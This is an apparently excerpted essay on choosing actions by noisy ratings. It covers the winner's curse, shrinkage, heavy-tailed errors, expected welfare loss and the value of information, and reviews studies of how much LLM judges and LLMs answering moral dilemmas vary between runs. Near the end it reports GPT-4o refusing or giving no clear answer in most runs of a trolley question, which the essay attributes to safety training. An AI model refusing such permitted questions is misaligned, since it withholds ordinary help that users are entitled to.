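Comparisons with the status quo often combine both differences. Hu and Tang found that after the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instructions. If proposed changes have an average effect of μ, true effects vary around μ with variance s², and the estimated gain has independent noise with variance e², a change is worth making only if its estimated gain exceeds

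−μ · e²/s²

For example, suppose the average change makes things 1 point worse, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 2. A change then needs an estimated gain of more than 4 points to have a positive expected effect. A procedure that accepts any positive estimate will often make things worse.

If the prior and the noise figures are right, shrinkage removes the curse. Each shrunken value is the expected true welfare given the ratings, including for whichever action ranks first. But according to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026), the estimate needs a further correction if someone tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the successful tests. A council that reran its procedure until the bus won, and then quoted only that run, would need this correction.

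### Where does the prior come from?

Ben-Haim objects to this remedy because it doesn't specify where to get the prior. This is a serious difficulty because the choice of action can depend on the prior. In the example with ratings of 2.0 and 1.5, raising the prior variance from 1 to above 2 makes the first action rank highest again, as does keeping the variance at 1 and raising the prior mean above 0.67. Two people who agree on every rating and on the noise can therefore disagree about what to do if their priors differ.

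One answer is to estimate the prior from the ratings themselves, using their average as the prior mean and their variance minus the noise variance as the prior variance τ². Berman, Zhang and Zhao warn in *Valuing Winners* (2026) that this estimate of τ² is unreliable when there are few options. Shrinking ratings towards their average can also undervalue an option that really is far better than the others.

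Mudd and colleagues at Meta estimate the prior from past experiments. Their method also shrinks extreme results less than the simple formula does. If the past experiments suggest a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance is 1, their method shrinks a rating of 2 to 1.1 and a rating of 10 to 9.6, while the simple formula shrinks them to 1 and 5. Shrinking extreme results less is sensible if the noise is normal, since a result ten standard deviations from zero is almost certainly not luck. But it is risky if the rater occasionally makes large errors, because the method would keep nearly all of each error.

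A well-estimated prior doesn't guarantee better choices in practice. In Hu and Tang's experiments, shrinking the winners' measured advantages over the other versions in their round brought the average advantage within 0.6 points of the true average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. Yet a Bayesian rule with a prior from a pilot run did no better over whole runs than accepting any version with a higher score. The rule assumes fresh test questions each time, but the system reused the same ones.

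### Estimating the winner's value or choosing well

Berman and colleagues separate three quantities that discussions of the curse often mix up. Applied to the council's third run, in which the bus won with a rating of 53, they are:

- the winner's rating minus its own true welfare (53 − 50 = 3)
- the winner's rating minus the best action's true welfare (53 − 52 = 1)
- the best action's true welfare minus the winner's, which is called *regret* (52 − 50 = 2)

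The first quantity always equals the sum of the other two. Correcting the rating changes the first two, but it changes regret only if it also changes which action is chosen.

They compared correction methods in simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 people. *Cross-fitting* splits the data in half, picks the winner on one half and estimates its value on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. This was the best way to estimate the winner's value without bias when the treatments were equal or moderately different. When they differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected estimate was best. Choosing on all the data without correction was best for limiting regret at every gap above zero between the treatments.

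Splitting the data increases regret because it leaves less evidence for the choice. Halving the number of ratings doubles the noise variance, so a 5% chance of reversal would rise to 12%. A council that wants both a good choice and an accurate figure can use all its ratings to choose and then have the winner rated again. The new rating is still noisy, but it isn't subject to the curse because it played no part in the selection. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

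The result on regret isn't evidence against shrinkage when some ratings are noisier than others, because Berman and colleagues' shrinkage method moves the estimates for two treatments towards their midpoint and so can never change which treatment has the higher estimate.

### Errors with heavy tails

When noise is normally distributed, a longer list of actions usually leads the procedure to choose an action with higher true welfare, even though it misses the best action more often. If true welfare and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen action's true welfare averages 0.4 above that of a random action when there are 2 actions, 1.1 above when there are 10 and 1.8 above when there are 100.

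This can fail if the error has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. A misplaced decimal point can cause such an error. If one rating in 200 contains an error large enough to rank any action first, at least one such error occurs in 1% of choices between 2 actions and 63% of choices among 200.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) work out how the expected true value of the top-rated option changes as the number of options grows, assuming that true values are bounded and errors don't depend on them. With normal errors, it keeps rising towards the maximum true value. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off below that maximum. With heavier tails, it eventually falls back to the average of all the options, so the procedure does no better than picking at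 random.

The reason is that a very high rating has two possible explanations, a good action with a somewhat smaller error or an ordinary action with a somewhat larger one. Suppose one action in ten is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The chance that an action with a given rating is one of the good ones is:

| Rating | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 23% | 25% |
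| 5 | 91% | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 23% | 14% |
| 100 | about 100% | 23% | 10% |

The errors follow a standard normal, Laplace or Student's t distribution, the last with 3 degrees of freedom. Under the normal distribution, an error of 5 is about 90 times less likely than an error of 4, so a rating of 5 is strong evidence that the action is the good one. Under the heavy-tailed t distribution, an error of 5 is only about half as likely as an error of 4, and an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a rating of 100 is almost no evidence about whether the action is the good one.

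In the last column, an action rated 10 has lower expected welfare than one rated 2. With heavy-tailed noise, the top-rated action may not be the best choice even if all the ratings are equally noisy. The rule that shrinkage preserves the order of equally noisy ratings depends on the noise being normal, or at least not heavy-tailed.

The tail of true welfare matters as well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent of true value and have thin enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, then selecting for ever higher ratings yields ever higher true value. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the error has a heavier tail than the true value, and a very high measurement is much more likely to come from a large error than from a high true value. How far to trust a rating well above the rest therefore depends on whether exceptionally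 good actions are more common than exceptionally large errors.

Normally distributed noise can also lead the procedure to choose bad actions if the noise is larger for those actions. Suppose good actions are worth 1 and have noise with a standard deviation of 1, while bad ones are worth 0 and have noise with a standard deviation of 3. A bad action is then about 1,500 times as likely as a good one to get a rating above 5, so the highest-rated actions on a long list will be mostly bad. Gui and colleagues show that in such cases the procedure can do worse than picking at random. In one simulation where choices got worse as the list grew, the ratings still put 83% of pairs in the right order. A rater who understands familiar policies well but harmful new ones poorly could make errors of this kind.

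Gui and colleagues also looked for bad tails in real scores. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question, and checked whether the highest-scored eighth were correct less often than average. This happened in 6 of the 65 combinations, all of which involved writing computer code. With one of these models, InternLM2-7B, picking the top-scored of 32 programs gave a correct one 17 percentage points less often than picking at random. Bad tails were uncommon in this test, but a test with only 32 answers per question could miss errors that appear once in a thousand ratings.

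## How much welfare does a reversal cost?

So far, every reversal has counted the same, whether the chosen action was nearly as good as the best or much worse. A utilitarian cares about how much welfare the mistake loses. With two actions, a reversal loses exactly the margin, Δ. With normal noise and no bias, the average loss over many runs of one case is therefore

expected welfare loss = Δ · Φ(−Δ/σ_D)

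The council's margin is 2 points and its σ_D is about 5, so it chooses wrongly 34% of the time. It loses an average of 0.69 points per run, compared with 1 point if it tossed a coin.

| Margin | Chance of a reversal | Flip rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1σ_D | 46% | 50% | 0.05σ_D |
| 0.5σ_D | 31% | 43% | 0.15σ_D |
| 0.75σ_D | 23% | 35% | 0.17σ_D |
| 1σ_D | 16% | 27% | 0.16σ_D |
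| 2σ_D | 2.3% | 4.4% | 0.05σ_D |
| 3σ_D | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.004σ_D |

The expected loss is zero at a tie and peaks at about 0.17σ_D when the margin is about 0.75σ_D. Beyond that point it falls, because the chance of a reversal shrinks faster than the margin grows. For a given amount of noise, a reversal is less likely when it would lose more welfare.

The second half of that rule depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution. If we know only that the noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ_D, Cantelli's inequality limits the expected loss to Δσ_D²/(σ_D² + Δ²), which is at most half of σ_D. At a margin of 3σ_D this limit is still 0.3σ_D, about 74 times the expected loss under normal noise. A rater who occasionally makes large errors can therefore lose a lot of welfare on choices that should be easy.

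With more than two actions, the expected loss is the sum of each wrong action's shortfall times the chance of choosing it. In the earlier case where four proposals each trailed the clinic by 2 points, the council chose wrongly 61% of the time but lost only 1.2 points on average.

### Flip rates don't measure harm

Margins of 0.1σ_D and 2σ_D have the same expected loss, although two runs disagree half the time in the first case and 4% of the time in the second. Ranking these cases by flip rate would make the first seem much worse.

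The flip rate also doesn't measure the stakes. Suppose a national ministry uses the same procedure to choose between two health programmes, with a margin of 2,000 points and a σ_D of 5,000. Its margin-to-noise ratio is 0.4, the same as the council's, so it has the same 34% chance of a reversal and the same 45% flip rate. But its expected loss is 690 points, compared with 0.69 for the council.

A procedure that chooses wrongly much less often can still lose more welfare on average if each wrong choice loses more. If the ministry cut σ_D to 1,000, it would choose wrongly only 2.3% of the time, a fifteenth as often as the council. It would still lose about 45 points per run on average, 66 times as much as the council.

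### Losses shrink faster than errors

The average welfare loss is smaller than you would expect from the reversal rate. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true differences and R the reliability of the estimated ones. Under the assumptions of the arccos formula, a procedure with error-free ratings would gain 0.4τ per case over tossing a coin. With rating errors, the procedure gains √R times as much, so it loses a fraction 1 − √R of the possible gain.

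| Reliability of the differences | Average reversal rate | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 29% |
| 0.70 | 18% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 7% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.5% |

At a reliability of 0.90, pairs with a margin below σ_D produce 81% of the reversals but only about 55% of the welfare loss. Halving the noise from there roughly halves the reversal rate, to 5%, but cuts the loss to about a quarter of its previous level. Less noise prevents some reversals, and the remaining ones lose less welfare because they occur only at smaller margins.

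Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Programmers had noticed that these programs often perform almost perfectly while their estimates are still far off. The *action gap* is the difference between the true values of two available actions, which is the same as the margin. In an example from Farahmand's slides, choosing between cake and broccoli is easy even without knowing exactly how good each is, because the gap is large. With two cakes, it is "Not a big deal if we choose the wrong one!" because the gap is small.

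The theorem assumes that small gaps are uncommon. Specifically, the chance of a situation with a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where a higher ζ means fewer close calls. If no estimate is off by more than ε, then

average loss ≤ C · c · (2ε)^(1+ζ)

The main step of the proof uses the same worst-case limit as for the council's totals. A mistake is possible only when the gap is at most 2ε, so each mistake loses at most 2ε. Situations with such gaps occur at most a fraction c·(2ε)^ζ of the time, and multiplying this fraction by the maximum loss gives the bound. The constant C allows for one wrong action leading the agent into situations that a perfect agent would seldom meet.

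With ζ = 0, the assumption doesn't limit how common close calls are, and halving the error halves the bound. With ζ = 1, halving the error cuts the bound to a quarter. The normal case above behaves like ζ = 1, since the chance that the margin falls below a small value is roughly proportional to that value. In Farahmand's simulation of a walk along a chain of 500 positions, the error in the estimates shrank by 5% per round of computation, while the loss shrank by about 9%.

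Coey and Hung (2023), in *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization*, found the same pattern for errors in the prior used to shrink ratings. When a decision-maker selects a fixed share of many options, using an estimated prior instead of the true one loses welfare in proportion to the square of the prior's error. Under their assumptions, for a prior of a known general form, quadrupling the number of past cases halves the error in the prior and cuts the loss to a quarter. They confirmed this rate in simulations based on 4,677 tests of headlines and images from the website Upworthy. The share of wrong selections fell more slowly, at the same rate as the error in the prior.

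This result partly addresses the worry that two people with different priors can choose different options. If both priors are nearly right, the two people will disagree only about options of almost equal expected value. This reassurance doesn't apply if either prior is badly wrong. The result also assumes that an option's noise is unrelated to its true value, which is false for a rater whose ratings of harmful policies are noisier than their ratings of good ones.

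### The value of perfect information

In use, a procedure has only an estimated lead. Let m be the best estimate of the leading action's true lead, after any shrinkage, and let s be the standard deviation of the true lead around that estimate. Choosing the leader loses nothing if it really is better. If it is worse, the choice loses the size of the difference. With normal uncertainty, the average loss is

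s · [φ(m/s) − (m/s) · Φ(−m/s)]

Decision analysts call this the *expected value of perfect information*, because learning the true difference before choosing would avoid exactly this loss. Raiffa and Schlaifer first discussed the expression in brackets in the 1960s, according to Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023) in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*.

Under the first formula, a true tie loses no welfare, whereas under this one an estimated tie has the largest expected loss for a given s, 0.4s, because the true difference could be large in either direction. A council that sees two nearly equal ratings therefore needs to know how uncertain the difference is before it concludes that little is at stake.

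Take the council's observed lead of 3 points again, with a σ_D of 5:

| Reliability of the differences | Chance that the choice is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.49 points |
| 0.5 | 34% | 0.79 points |
| 0.9 | 28% | 0.84 points |

The case with the highest chance of a mistake, a reliability of 0.1, has the lowest expected loss. True differences in welfare are usually small in this case, so a wrong choice usually loses little welfare.

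Analysts of medical decisions often test a recommendation by varying an uncertain input and checking how likely the recommendation is to change. In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, Felli and Hazen (1998) argued that this can dramatically overstate how sensitive a decision is, because the change in payoff is often small. The value of perfect information also accounts for the size of that change, because it equals the chance that the decision changes multiplied by the average payoff forgone when it does.

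*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) re-examines a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer, which had recommended surgery followed by radiation, with 108 quality-adjusted weeks of survival. The original analysts varied the inputs to see how easily each could change the recommendation, and judged the choice at least somewhat sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen estimated that perfect information about any one of the five would be worth less than about nine days (1.2% of the 108 weeks). The most valuable single input to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which wasn't among the five. These values depend on the probability distributions that Felli and Hazen assigned to the inputs, which they based on ranges and comments in the original paper.

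### Choosing without a significance test

The usual practice in medicine is to keep the standard treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant advantage for the new one. The health economist Claxton, in *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), rejected this as a rule for deciding what to fund. Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, summarise the argument as saying that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain the difference. Uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about further research.

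The blog post *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* explains that the health service must use one of the treatments, so it can't avoid choosing by calling the evidence inconclusive. It also explains that patients lose as much from wrongly keeping the old treatment as from wrongly adopting the new one, if the difference in benefit is the same. Bader, Cossin and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies*, add that a significance test guards against adopting a treatment when there is truly no difference, which is a mistake with no consequences.

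*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes Manski and Tetenov's comparison of the expected losses from two ways of using a trial with 145 patients per treatment. Choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial had its largest expected loss, about 0.01, when the true effect was about 0.03. At that effect, it chose wrongly about 35% of the time. The largest expected loss from a standard significance test was more than four times as high, at about 0.05. It occurred when the true effect was about 0.08, where the test led to the wrong choice about 60% of the time.

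Not everyone would choose by expected value alone. *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis* proposes a rule for risk-averse decision-makers that adjusts a treatment's expected value for the expected loss from recommending it. If the rule subtracts that loss from the treatment's expected advantage over the standard one, and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a new treatment needs about a 61% chance of being better to be recommended. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) selects rules by the whole distribution of their losses, not just the average. Both approaches suit someone who especially wants to avoid large mistakes, but a utilitarian who maximises expected welfare has no reason to adopt them.

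### Should a utilitarian mind close-call reversals?

If the true margin is small, choosing the wrong action loses little welfare, so a utilitarian seems to have little reason to object. This holds for a single choice if the ratings cover all the welfare at stake. Most objections concern multiple choices or ratings that omit some of the welfare at stake, but some appeal to values other than welfare.

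One objection is that the procedure treats like cases differently. Suppose two families in identical circumstances apply for a housing grant in different months, each competing with another applicant whose need is almost as great. The procedure gives the first family the grant and turns the second away. The grant is worth 50 points to whoever gets it, but the margin may be only 1 point in each case, because when one family loses, another gains nearly as much.

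A utilitarian can count some of what is wrong here. If the second family finds out, it may feel cheated, and other people may stop trusting the council. The ratings should include these losses of welfare. But someone may think the council wronged the second family even if nobody ever finds out. That complaint is about fairness, and an act utilitarian can't give it any weight of its own. The same is true of the complaint that another family's gain doesn't make up for the second family's loss of 50 points.

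Coey and Hung acknowledge a similar problem in teacher evaluation. A policy-maker who wants to retain the teachers who help students most may also care about how many teachers are wrongly dismissed. Dismissal reduces a teacher's welfare, and a measure based only on students' results omits that loss. Once the total includes it, any further objection to wrongful dismissal rests on a value other than welfare, such as giving people what they deserve.

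A procedure that keeps changing its choice also lowers welfare because people can't plan around it, and this loss can be larger than the loss from the reversals themselves. Suppose the council chooses afresh each year between the clinic extension and the night bus, the clinic is better by 2 points a year, and σ_D is 5. Reversals lose 0.69 points a year on average. If each switch loses another 3 points, because residents have sold cars or staff have moved, and the choice changes in 45% of years, switching adds an average loss of 1.36 points a year. The total is 2.04 points, slightly more than the 2 points a year the council would lose by running the bus permanently. Keeping whichever action won the first run would lose only 0.69 points a year on average.

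In this example, the flip rate measures a harm, but the harm comes from switching rather than from choosing the worse action. A procedure that rates each year's options in isolation leaves this harm out. Including it in the ratings fixes the problem.

The objection that small losses accumulate is also about welfare. Bader and colleagues calculated the value of perfect information for a planned trial of telemedicine for nursing-home residents with chronic wounds. If the trial enrolled 100 participants and found the expected differences, telemedicine would have a 94.5% chance of being the better choice, and the remaining uncertainty would cost only about €14 per patient. But France has about 52,000 such patients a year, so the expected loss over 20 years is €10.4 million after discounting.

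A utilitarian should add up such losses even when each one is small. If the council made 1,000 separate choices between two actions with a σ_D of 5 and normal noise, it would lose at most about 850 points in total. Whether that is a lot depends on what the council could do to prevent the loss.

When a choice is irreversible, the action with the higher estimated welfare may not be the better one to take now. Suppose the clinic leads the bus by an estimated 1 point over ten years, with an uncertainty of 5 points. The council can cancel the bus but can never undo the clinic, and running the bus for a year would reveal the true difference. Compared with running the bus for all ten years, building the clinic now is worth 1 point more, while running the bus for a year and then building the clinic only if it is truly better is worth 2.3 points more.

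Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, reached a similar conclusion about NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. They argued that if approving a treatment would commit the health service to large costs it can't recover, NICE may be right to withhold approval even if the treatment is expected to be worth its price. Approval can also prevent further trials, since doctors may consider it unethical to deny some patients an approved treatment. This is consistent with the 1999 argument, which concerned choices that nobody can defer. All these considerations are about welfare, and the procedure can include them by treating "try the bus and reconsider in a year" as a separate action.

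Bias raises a different objection, because it can make a choice look close when it isn't. Suppose the clinic is truly better by 20 points, but a bias of 19 points in favour of the bus reduces the clinic's average lead in the ratings to 1 point. With a σ_D of 1, the procedure chooses the bus in 16% of runs. Someone who took the margin to be 1 point would calculate an expected loss of 0.16 points, but the actual expected loss is 3.2 points.

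Dakin and Wordsworth give a real example from a trial of treatments for unexplained infertility. Insemination led to about six more births per 100 women than no treatment, at a cost of £5,604 per extra birth, but the difference in births was not statistically significant. Cost-minimisation analysis treats such a difference as zero and selects the cheaper option, here no treatment. It also put the value of further evidence close to zero, so someone who saw only its results would not have known that anything important was at stake. A full analysis that valued a birth at £10,000 favoured insemination and put the value of perfect information at £11.4 million across the UK. On the trial's central estimate, choosing no treatment would forgo benefits worth about £260 per couple.

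## How noisy are language models as raters, and do their choices flip?

The welfare that a procedure loses to noise depends on σ_D. For a language model, σ_D is easy to measure by asking the same question many times and seeing how much the answers vary. Most published measurements come from a related use, in which one model, called a *judge*, compares or scores the answers that other models give to users. Developers often use such judges, and researchers have rerun them thousands of times. Because judges rate the quality of an answer rather than the welfare an action would produce, their flip rates can't be used as estimates for a welfare procedure. But the measurements do show where the variation comes from and how large it can get.

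### One comparison, fifty times

Yagubyan, whose average of 13.6% came up earlier, used 29 tasks from ten categories, including writing, coding, maths and ethics. Each task came with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, made the 50 comparisons and also scored each answer separately 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. They are both well behind current models, and they ran at the default *temperature* of 1. Temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and at 0 the model should always take the most likely next word.

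Verdicts changed much more often on some questions than on others. On the median question, only 4% of runs went against the most common verdict with one judge and 6% with the other, and on about three questions in ten the verdict never changed. But on 28% of the questions, more than 20% of runs went against the most common verdict. The highest share was 56%, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie, so the most common verdict didn't need a majority. With the two judges averaged, the mean share was 2.9% on 14 questions and 23.6% on the other 15.

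This pattern would appear if choices with wide margins almost never flipped and choices with narrow margins flipped very often. But Yagubyan sorted the questions by their flip rates, so the split can't confirm that narrow margins caused the frequent flips. The pairs were also close by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so a broader set would flip less.

The separate scores are closer to what a welfare procedure collects. Averaged over 50 runs, the scores of the two answers to a question differed by 0.19 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 with GPT-4.1-mini. A single score had noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so if the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error in the difference, σ_D, is about 0.85 points. At these average gaps, the normal formula gives a 41% chance that one pair of scores from GPT-4o-mini puts the two answers in the opposite order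 from its long-run averages, and a 34% chance for GPT-4.1-mini. In direct comparisons, the same models' choices differed from their usual choice only about 14% of the time.

That calculation is rough, because it ignores ties, uses one noise figure for both judges and gives every question the average gap. Still, the difference is large. One explanation is that a model that sees both answers at once makes some of the same errors about both, and these cancel. Yagubyan concludes instead that a forced choice produces a winner even where the scores show no real difference. Both interpretations fit the data, since nobody knows which answers were truly better.

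The intraclass correlation of the repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are low partly because nearly all the answers were good, so their average scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

### Variation at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still varied on 7 of the 29 questions, and they split evenly on one of those.

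*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to repeat their runs even at temperature 0, because random word choice is only one source of variation. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. Rounding errors can also vary between runs, because they depend on the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order can depend on which other requests it is processing at the same time. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

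Ayyagari measured the variation that remains in judgments at temperature 0, using four judges and running each test ten times. Ayyagari considers rounding and related effects the probable cause but didn't test them. On the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed answer from an early version of GPT-4, which makes 5,000 comparisons per run. AlpacaEval 2 works the same way with 805 prompts. On MT-Bench, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari checked how often the higher-scoring model in a pair changed from one run to another.

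| Judge | Arena-Hard (direct comparison) | AlpacaEval 2 (direct comparison) | MT-Bench (separate scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | not completed | 14.7% |

The table gives the share of pairs of runs that disagree. On that measure, Yagubyan's 2.8% and 7.9% could be as high as 5.4% and 14.6%, so the two studies' results are closer than they look. The studies also used different material, since Yagubyan picked close pairs and Ayyagari compared models of very different strength with one old baseline. The true rates may be higher than the table shows, because the servers may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of computing a new one.

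On Arena-Hard, Sonnet 4.5 flipped about 40 times as often as Haiku, with the same questions and the same cloud service. One model's noise figure is therefore a poor guide to another's, even when both models come from the same company. The two Sonnet models also flipped much more when they scored answers separately than when they compared them. This difference may not be due to the scoring method alone, because the prompts differed and a change from a lead to a tie counts as a flip, but it is consistent with Yagubyan's scores.

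Few comparisons have a flip rate close to the average. With Gemini as judge, 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons came out the same in all ten runs. In the other 12.5%, two randomly chosen runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The disagreement rate would be 20% if one run out of ten differed from the rest and 56% if the runs split evenly, so when Gemini's choices vary at all, they usually vary a lot. The other three judges had similar rates, between 34% and 40%, on the comparisons where their choices varied, so the judges differ mainly in how often their choices vary at all.

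A judge's 5% flip rate is therefore a poor guide for the town council. The judge's choice between the clinic and the bus is probably either fixed or close to a coin toss, so the rate either overstates or understates how often that choice would flip.

### Why a ranking can hold still while verdicts flip

Gemini's flips barely changed its ranking of the ten models. In all ten runs, the same model ranked first and the same models made up the top three and the top five. No model went from beating the baseline overall to losing to it.

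These results are compatible because a model's rank depends on hundreds of verdicts, and independent errors in them largely cancel. If two runs disagree on 4.9% of comparisons, the average variance of a single verdict is about half that, or 0.025. A win rate averages 500 verdicts, so its variance is 0.025/500 and its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. The difference between two models' win rates then has a standard deviation of 1 point. Two models that are truly 5 points apart will almost never swap ranks, although about 25 of the 500 verdicts on each model change from one run to the next.

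Models with almost equal win rates can change order between runs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick won 39.6% of its comparisons and Llama 3.3 70B won 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their order in four of the ten runs. By the same calculation, σ_D is about 0.8 points here, so the margin-to-noise ratio is a little under 0.4 and the chance of a reversal is 36%.

With the noisier judges, even the set of top-ranked models often changed between runs. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard changed in more than half of all pairs of runs, and Sonnet 4.6's top five changed in 53%. Haiku almost never flips a verdict, yet its top five changed in at least 36% of pairs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place and a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them.

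Averages are also more consistent than single answers on personality questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports on 50 models that answered many questionnaires. For three items that appeared twice with identical wording, a model's two answers matched exactly 70.5% of the time and correlated at 0.55. For another 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' averages over all 35 correlated at 0.915.

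Which of the two levels matters depends on how a welfare procedure builds its totals. A council that asks a model once whether the clinic or the bus is better relies on a single verdict. If it instead sums separate ratings for several hundred residents, its total behaves more like a win rate. Variation between reruns should mostly cancel in such a sum, since each request gets its own random draws. Errors shared by all the residents' ratings won't cancel, and if they are the same in every run, reruns won't reveal them either.

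Changing the judge changed the rankings more than rerunning the same judge did. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 18% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although some of this disagreement may come from long answers that the test cut off. Yagubyan's two judges had the same usual preference on only 22 of the 29 questions.

### Repeatable but wrong

Rerunning a model can't reveal an error that it repeats in every run. Researchers find such errors by changing something that shouldn't affect the rating, or by using questions with known answers. Norman and colleagues did both. They also reran judges three to five times with caching turned off.

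Agreement between identical runs averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Swapping the order of the two answers had a larger effect, changing the median judge's verdict in 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. On JudgeBench, it changed 25% of verdicts for Llama 3.3 70B and 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

Qwen 3 8B, the judge that agreed with itself most often on MT-Bench, picked the correct answer on JudgeBench 64.5% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. If it is nearly as stable on those questions, rerunning it would not correct most of its mistakes. Among the newer judges, Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.6% right and had almost no preference for either position, but GPT-5.4 favoured one position about 58% of the time. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, which may have increased its bias.

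A rater's preference for a position can be hard to distinguish from a preference for an answer. GPT-4o-mini usually preferred answer A on 21 of Yagubyan's 29 questions. The paper calls this a bias towards the first position, but GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, so it may have been favouring its own style.

Wording also affects verdicts. Yagubyan reworded the instructions for ten questions without changing their meaning, gave both versions to two judges, and found that the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of these changes may be noise, because each version ran only 20 times per question, and when a judge is nearly evenly split, the majority can differ between two sets of 20 runs by chance.

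### Moral questions

Tests on moral questions are closer in subject, but most of them mix run-to-run noise with other kinds of variation.

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models how far they agreed with nine statements from a psychological scale of utilitarian attitudes. One statement is that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if it could help others a great deal. Some of the statements concern impartial help for strangers, and others harming a few people to benefit a larger number. Each model rated each statement from 1 to 7 under six versions of the instructions, ten times per version. Some versions reversed the scale so that a tendency to pick high numbers would cancel out in the average.

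That gave two measurements per model, one for each type of statement. The team discarded five of the 30 measurements as too inconsistent to report, using a cut-off they chose by looking at a chart of the variances. Picking numbers from 1 to 7 at random gives a standard deviation of 2. The discarded measurements had standard deviations between 2.28 and 2.76, so those models often gave ratings at opposite ends of the scale.

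The 25 models that passed had standard deviations from 0.96 to 1.85. These seem large for a seven-point scale, but they don't isolate rating noise because they pool repeats, wordings and different statements. A model with perfectly steady views would still have a large standard deviation if it agreed with some statements and not with others. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and they rated principles, not the effects of particular actions.

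Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, kept the dilemma fixed and varied the question. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, stopping the trolley requires pushing someone off a bridge. Four OpenAI models answered each version 100 times. The original wording named the dilemma without describing it and asked "Should I...?". The table shows how often some of them said yes to sacrificing one person:

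| Model and dilemma | Original wording | "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | Dilemma described in full | "Is it morally permissible...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| o3, trolley | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |

Under the original wording of the lever case, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs, said yes in 14% and said no in 17%, so the change in wording didn't move it from opposing the lever to favouring it. Himmelreich attributes the refusals and unclear answers to safety training that reacts to a request for advice. GPT-4o-mini's swing from 0% to 92% on the footbridge case is weaker evidence of instability than it seems, because "Should I push him?" and "Is it permissible to push him?" are different questions, and someone can consistently answer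 no to the first and yes to the second. Anyone using a welfare procedure would need to specify which question it is meant to answer before counting either response as an error.

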